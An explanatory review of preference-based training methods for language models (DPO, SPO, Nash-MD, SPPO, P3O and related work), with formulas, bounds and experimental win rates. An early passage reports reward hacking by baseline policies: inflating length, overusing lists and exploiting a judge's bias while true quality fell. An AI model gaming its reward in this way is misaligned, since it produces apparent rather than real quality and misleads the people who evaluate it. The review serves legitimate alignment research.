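Gupta and colleagues tested both algorithms on summarizing Reddit posts, with a 770-million-parameter policy, and on answering as a helpful assistant, with an 8-billion-parameter policy. They compared them with DPO, the basic reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE with a reward model, and Nash-EMA, a relative of SPO that uses a preference model without pessimism. They did not include SPO itself. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, judged each pair of answers in both orders. The table gives P3O's win rate when each method used its best checkpoint. In the last column, the judge was told to prefer helpful answers that were not overly verbose.

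| P3O against | Summaries | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65% | 69% | 60% |
| REINFORCE | 63% | 54% | 60% |
| Nash-EMA | 66% | 33% | 59% |
| PRPO | 53% | 59% | 51% |

The baselines showed signs of reward hacking. On the helpfulness task, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA produced responses 40–50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO, and REINFORCE formatted nearly all of its responses as lists. On the summarization task, when REINFORCE had only a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, its own reward model still rated it the winner of almost every comparison with the starting model, while Gemini's rating kept falling. P3O did not decline with longer training, even with a penalty of only 0.00001, whereas on summaries REINFORCE did best with a penalty of 0.1 and DPO with a penalty of 1.

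However, the judge's instructions may account for part of P3O's lead. Gupta and colleagues attribute Nash-EMA's win on helpfulness partly to Gemini's tendency to favor long answers. On the summarization task, though, the prompt described the judge as a rater "who prefers very short and high quality summaries." P3O beat Nash-EMA only when the judge's instructions favored brevity. The study used no human raters, who could have helped settle whether the longer answers were better or just exploited the judge's bias.

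The comparison between P3O and PRPO is the most informative about reward models, because both are pessimistic but only PRPO uses a reward model. Gupta and colleagues interpret P3O's lead as an advantage of general preference models. The lead is clear on helpfulness, small on summaries and almost absent when the judge favors concise answers. PRPO also beat Nash-EMA 58% of the time on summaries, despite using a reward model. Allowing for errors in the learned model seems to have mattered more on that task than whether the model scored responses singly or in pairs.

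Dann later applied a similar idea to simulators, where a policy can exploit errors in the simulated physics. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), Dann, Mansour and Mohri train the simulator in a zero-sum game against a policy that maximizes the gap between its simulated and real returns. In control tasks, this reduced prediction errors in the most important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. They propose using the same framework to address reward hacking in RLHF.

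### Using flawed reward models

Dann has also worked on making better use of reward models. In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) study whether existing reward models can reduce the number of comparisons that people have to make. Such a model might come from a related task or from a simple rule, such as word overlap with an expert's summary. The algorithm starts without information about which models are good. It uses them to choose which responses raters compare, then trains the final policy on the raters' choices.

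The theory relies on the usual penalty, whose strength is β. To learn about the best policy π*, the agent needs data that include the responses π* would produce. Huang and colleagues measure how well a policy π provides such data by averaging π*(y)/π(y) over responses y drawn from π*. This coverage coefficient is 1 if the two policies are identical, and it becomes very large if π rarely produces responses that π* favors. They proved that

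coverage coefficient ≤ 1 + κ × (gap of π) / β

where the gap is how far π falls short of π* in penalized reward. A policy that is nearly as good as the best one therefore also produces the best responses often enough to learn about them.

This isn't true without the penalty, because a policy that always picks the worse of two options can have a tiny gap and still never try the better one. That is why the agents in Dann's earlier work had to spend time on unfamiliar actions. With the penalty, collecting data from the best available policy also helps with exploration. But κ is roughly e^(2R/β), where R is the highest possible reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, κ is about 485 million, so the bound is informative only when the gap is extremely small.

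Their algorithm, Transfer Policy Optimization (TPO), divides its time between ordinary online learning and collecting data with the most promising policy. It chooses that policy from those derived from the existing reward models and one trained on all the data so far. With W reward models, regret after T rounds is at most of order W√T early on and √T eventually, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on R and β. Earlier bounds for online RLHF also grow with the complexity of the set of possible policies.

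The experiment used a simpler version of the algorithm that picks whichever policy wins most often against the one in training. Huang and colleagues trained an 80-million-parameter summarizer with four flawed sources of reward, using a separate reward model in place of human raters. After three rounds, it beat a summarizer trained with repeated DPO without the extra sources 54.0% of the time (±1.2 points). It won 50.6% against a version that always used the best source, close to a tie, although the algorithm had no information about which source was best. By the third round, the algorithm had stopped using the sources and returned to its own policy.

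This qualifies the case for doing without reward models, but only for preferences that a score can explain. The theory and the experiment both assume Bradley–Terry preferences, so they don't cover circular preferences, where SPO had its clearest advantage. When preferences are consistent and comparisons are expensive to collect, a flawed reward model can be worth keeping to help choose what people compare. Its errors do limited damage because the policy still learns from the raters' choices. Huang and colleagues left games between policies, the setting SPO uses, for future research.

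## How does SPO compare with DPO, Nash learning and later self-play methods?

DPO trains a policy on comparisons that already exist. In SPO, Nash learning and most later self-play methods, the policy keeps producing new responses and a judge compares them. Experiments on language models provide fairly good evidence that using fresh responses helps. The benefit of treating preferences as a game is harder to isolate, because the published comparisons usually change the judge as well.

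### DPO and its fixed dataset

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains how DPO recovers the reward from the policy, by rearranging the formula for RLHF's best policy under a penalty of strength β:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y a response, π the trained policy, π_ref the starting policy and Z(x) the factor that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only differences. If raters preferred response w to response l, DPO's loss on that pair is

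−log σ( β log( π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x) ) − β log( π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x) ) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). The two terms inside σ are the implicit rewards of w and l. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l. The implied chance that w wins rises only from 50% to about 53%. To reach 90%, the ratio between the two probabilities has to grow about 3.5 billion times.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO and reported that, with almost no tuning, the method performed similarly to or better than existing RLHF algorithms. It left open how well a DPO policy handles responses unlike those in its training data.

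In the SPO paper, Swamy and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "The ___ orbits around the ___", where each blank can be earth, sun or moon. The data contain one comparison, in which moon–earth is preferred to moon–sun. Suppose that two policies nearly always start with "moon" but, because training is imperfect, start with "earth" with a small probability ε. The first policy always fills the second blank with "earth". The second writes "earth" after "moon" and "sun" after "earth". When they start with "earth", the first policy says that the earth orbits around the earth, while the second correctly says that it orbits around the sun. But both produce moon–earth with probability 1 − ε and never produce moon–sun. DPO's loss depends only on those two probabilities, so it is the same for both policies.

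SPO would occasionally sample the slip, and a competent judge would mark it down. This advantage depends on the judge having information beyond the dataset, since a judge trained only on that one comparison could not tell the two policies apart either. Slips are more likely in longer responses. Swamy and colleagues concede that DPO would probably avoid the problem if developers repeated it often on fresh comparisons. They suggest the same remedy for DPO's failure to reach the Minimax Winner.

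### Which parts of DPO matter

Dann and two Google colleagues also studied learning from fixed datasets. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) treat DPO and many of its variants as one procedure with interchangeable parts. The main choices are the loss function, the policy whose probabilities normalize π (π_ref in DPO), and any extra constraint on the policy. Since the SPO paper had shown that DPO can't reach the Minimax Winner in general, they chose a weaker target, π*, which minimizes the expected loss on every pair of responses. They assume that such a policy exists. For DPO with Bradley–Terry preferences, π* is the policy that RLHF is meant to find.

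If a policy's expected loss is within ε of the target's, its average distance from π* is at most

√(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R / 2) × Cε/c

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which RLHF normally uses for its penalty. C describes coverage. It limits how much larger the policy's errors can be on responses that π* would produce than on those in the data. R limits how far apart the normalized log-probabilities of two responses can be. The curvature c measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum.

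DPO's logistic loss flattens out once the preferred response scores far above the other, so c shrinks exponentially as R grows. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) instead uses a squared loss, which sets a target for the score gap and has the same curvature everywhere. As Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, the corresponding preference model is less realistic, because it makes the probability of winning a linear function of the score gap.

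They tested both losses on summarizing Reddit posts with a 770-million-parameter model, using Gemini 1.0 Ultra to judge the summaries. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with the squared loss it rose about as fast and stayed high. By the end, the average gap in log-probabilities was about 73 with the logistic loss and below 5 with the squared loss. The logistic loss had made both responses in each pair far less likely, especially the rejected one. This kept lowering the loss, even though the policy had nearly stopped producing the responses people preferred.

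Normalizing by the starting policy helped slightly but consistently with the squared loss, and made no clear difference with the logistic loss before the collapse. The experiment did not vary coverage, so it did not test that part of the theory. The bound also explains the direction of these results better than their size, since the factor e^R is above 10^31 when R is 73.

### Nash learning from human feedback

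The work closest to SPO is *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which Munos, Valko and colleagues published a month earlier. They train a preference model, then look for the equilibrium of a game between two language model policies. Wang and co-authors had already framed learning from preferences as a game between two policies, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

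Without a penalty, their target is the Minimax Winner. But their main algorithm, Nash-MD, solves a version in which both players pay for moving away from the starting policy. Player π's payoff against π′ is

P(π beats π′) − τ KL(π, π_ref) + τ KL(π′, π_ref)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. This game has exactly one equilibrium. In each round, Nash-MD mixes the current policy with the starting policy, then raises the probability of responses that beat the mixture:

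mix_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) × π_ref(y)^(ητ)

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ mix_t(y) × e^(η P(y beats mix_t))

The symbol ∝ means "rescaled to sum to 1", and η is the learning rate. If τ is zero, the mixture is the current policy, and the update becomes the one SPO uses for language models. SPO's current policy can keep circling the Minimax Winner, but in Nash-MD the repeated pull toward π_ref damps the circling. Munos and colleagues proved that after T rounds, the final policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

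However, the penalty changes the target. At this equilibrium, a rival policy's win rate can exceed 50% by up to τ times how much larger its KL divergence from the starting policy is than the equilibrium policy's. If τ is 0.01 and the rival's KL divergence is larger by 20, it can win up to 70% of comparisons.

Nash-MD's 1/T rate can't be compared directly with SPO's 1/√T because the two bounds measure different things. In terms of win rates, Nash-MD's bound also shrinks like 1/√T. With τ at 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, it guarantees that the final policy's win rates are within 20 percentage points of the equilibrium's, however many responses are possible. After the same number of rounds, SPO's bound is about 2 points with three options, but it grows with the number of options and guarantees nothing for responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

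A more practical difference is storage. SPO's guarantee covers the average of all its policies, so using that average requires keeping every one of them. Nash-MD needs only the current policy and the starting policy, which RLHF with a penalty also needs. But its theorem assumes a separate probability for every response. Rescaling the mixture of the two policies over all possible responses is impossible for a language model, so the practical version approximates it token by token.

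Munos and colleagues also describe MTPO, a 2024 method by Shani and co-authors for multi-turn conversations. It plays against the current policy rather than a mixture, and its final policy also converges. But how fast it converges depends on the smallest probability the starting policy gives to any response, which is tiny for a language model.

### What the summarization test showed

Munos and colleagues tested these ideas on summarization, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD, which gave the starting policy a weight of 0.125 in the mixture, beat the RLHF baseline 60% of the time. Plain self-play, the version nearest to SPO, won 49% of its comparisons with RLHF and lost 59% of those with the best Nash-MD. A policy trained only against the starting policy won just 15% of its comparisons with RLHF.

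The 60% came from the best of six mixing weights. The next two weights gave 52% and 56%, so part of the lead may be luck. Munos and colleagues warn against treating the test as a comparison with RLHF, because the RLHF baseline used a reward model while the other methods used a preference model, and either model may have been better trained. They also did little tuning. The comparison between self-play and Nash-MD is cleaner because both used the same preference model. It suggests that a partly fixed opponent helps.

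They also give a reason to prefer pairwise judges that applies even when preferences aren't circular. When preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the raters compared, so developers have to refit the scores after the policy changes and they collect new comparisons. The probability that people prefer one given response to another doesn't depend on which policy produced them, so a preference model can keep what it has learned and add the new data. With limited data this holds only approximately, because a preference model is also less accurate on unfamiliar responses.

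### SPPO and its relatives

Confusingly, there is a second method called Self-Play Preference Optimization. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, developed theirs independently of SPO and abbreviate it SPPO to keep the two apart. Both start from the same idealized update, the exponential one that Hedge uses, but SPO approximates it with an algorithm such as PPO. Wu and colleagues considered PPO hard to run stably on large language models, so they fit the update directly, by minimizing

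( log( π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − η( win rate of y − 1/2 ) )²

In each round, the current policy π_t produces several responses to each prompt, a judge compares them, and training moves the log-probability of each selected response toward its target. If η is 1, a response that wins 70% of its comparisons should become about 22% more likely, and one that wins 30% about 18% less likely. The 1/2 in the target approximates a rescaling factor that would take a lot of computation to estimate. The approximation is good for small steps because, on average, a policy wins exactly half of its comparisons with itself.

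This loss also addresses the collapse that Agarwal and colleagues observed. DPO and IPO control only the gap between two responses, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. Even the squared loss in Agarwal and colleagues' test lowered both probabilities somewhat. SPPO sets a separate target for each response, and the target for a winning response is always above its current probability.

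Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 60,000 prompts, with PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter network, as the judge. The trained model had a length-corrected win rate of 28.5% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated benchmark, a gain of more than 11 points. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they reached 38.8%. SPPO also did better than repeated DPO and IPO on several other benchmarks, where those methods' results tended to get worse as they optimized for PairRM's scores. These results are for small models from 2024, but they show that a self-play update close to SPO's can work on language models, which the SPO paper had not tested.

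Wu and colleagues describe three related methods from the same year:

- Online IPO, by Calandriello and co-authors, repeats IPO on pairs that the current policy generates, which amounts to searching for the equilibrium of the same game.
- Direct Nash Optimization, by Rosset and co-authors, fits differences in win rates with a cross-entropy loss in theory, but its practical version is repeated DPO with GPT-4 as the judge and GPT-4's answers added to the data.
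- REBEL, by Gao and co-authors, including Swamy, fits differences in reward with a squared loss, and becomes very similar to SPPO when the reward is a win rate.

The table compares the guarantees. "Starting" and "current" refer to policies.

| Method | Comparisons | What the theory covers | What must be stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fixed dataset | RLHF's target policy, given Bradley–Terry preferences and good coverage | Starting and current |
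| SPO | New ones during training | Average policy, near the Minimax Winner | All past policies for the guarantee, one in use |
| Nash-MD | New ones during training | Final policy, near the equilibrium with a penalty | Starting and current |
| SPPO | New ones each round | Average policy, near the Minimax Winner | All past policies for the guarantee, current and previous in use |

### The cost of comparing responses

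The extra computation for pairwise judging grows quickly with the number of responses per prompt. For 25 responses, judging every pair takes 300 comparisons instead of 25 reward-model scores.

Developers don't have to compare every pair, however. Nash-MD compares each response with only one from its opponent. The SPO paper also proves that, with a finite set of policies, one comparison per round is enough for the error to still shrink like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. But fewer comparisons make each reward noisier, which was already SPO's weakness in the control experiments. Developers can also reduce computation by using a small judge model. PairRM has less than a tenth as many parameters as the models that Wu and colleagues trained with it, so even many comparisons may take little compute relative to generating the responses.

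### Majorities and minorities

Some objections are to the Minimax Winner itself, so a better algorithm for finding it can't remove them. For example, Liu and colleagues showed that the Minimax Winner gives all the probability to a clear majority favorite, which applies to both SPO and SPPO.

Nash learning's penalty softens this. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A to B and the starting policy produces each half the time. The Minimax Winner always produces A. When τ, the strength of the penalty, is 0.1, the equilibrium of the penalized game produces A about 73% of the time. When τ is 0.01, it almost never produces B. The minority's share therefore depends on the starting policy and on τ, which Munos and colleagues introduce for a different purpose, to keep the policy where the preference model is reliable. Ordinary RLHF has a similar penalty with a similar side effect.

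The case for an equilibrium is stronger when no response has a majority over all the others. In one of Munos and colleagues' examples, three groups of 32%, 34% and 34% produce circular preferences, and the equilibrium produces the three responses 34%, 34% and 32% of the time. With a fitted score and no penalty, the policy can switch entirely from one response to another when the group sizes change slightly.

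### Why a learned judge helps

Methods that train a judge first usually beat DPO, even when the judge learns from the same comparisons. This is puzzling, because a judge can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it learned from. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues proved that RLHF and direct fitting give the same policy if reward models and policies can represent exactly the same scores and training finds the exact optimum.

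In experiments, they trained some summarizers with DPO on the original human comparisons and others with DPO on fresh responses. To get the fresh responses, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy and used a reward model trained on the same human data to pick the best and worst. Across datasets of different sizes, training on fresh responses raised the win rate by 10 to 12 points, as judged by GPT-4o. Nearly tripling the number of prompts added almost nothing, which counts against the idea that more samples simply make training easier.

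Their explanation is that judging is often easier than generating. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy must choose the right turn at every junction. A simple judge can therefore be learned from fewer comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that some simple judge would rate highly. In line with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

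The explanation also predicts that the gap should vanish when writing a response is about as easy as judging one. For two-word summaries, which are hardly harder to write than to judge, fresh responses added at most about one point. They added nothing when the preferences came from ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference summary. Applying ROUGE-L requires knowing the reference, and a policy that knew the reference could simply copy it. These tests make the explanation plausible, although Swamy and colleagues do not rule out other factors.

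The argument for SPO over DPO on a fixed dataset applies equally well to RLHF with an ordinary reward model. Swamy and colleagues suggest pairwise preference models as a further improvement, to handle circular preferences, but none of their experiments used one. A pairwise judge could also be harder to learn, since it has to capture relations between responses as well as the quality of each, and that would reduce the advantage. However, Wu and colleagues cite a finding by Munos and colleagues that predicting preferences directly can be more accurate than predicting them from Bradley–Terry scores.
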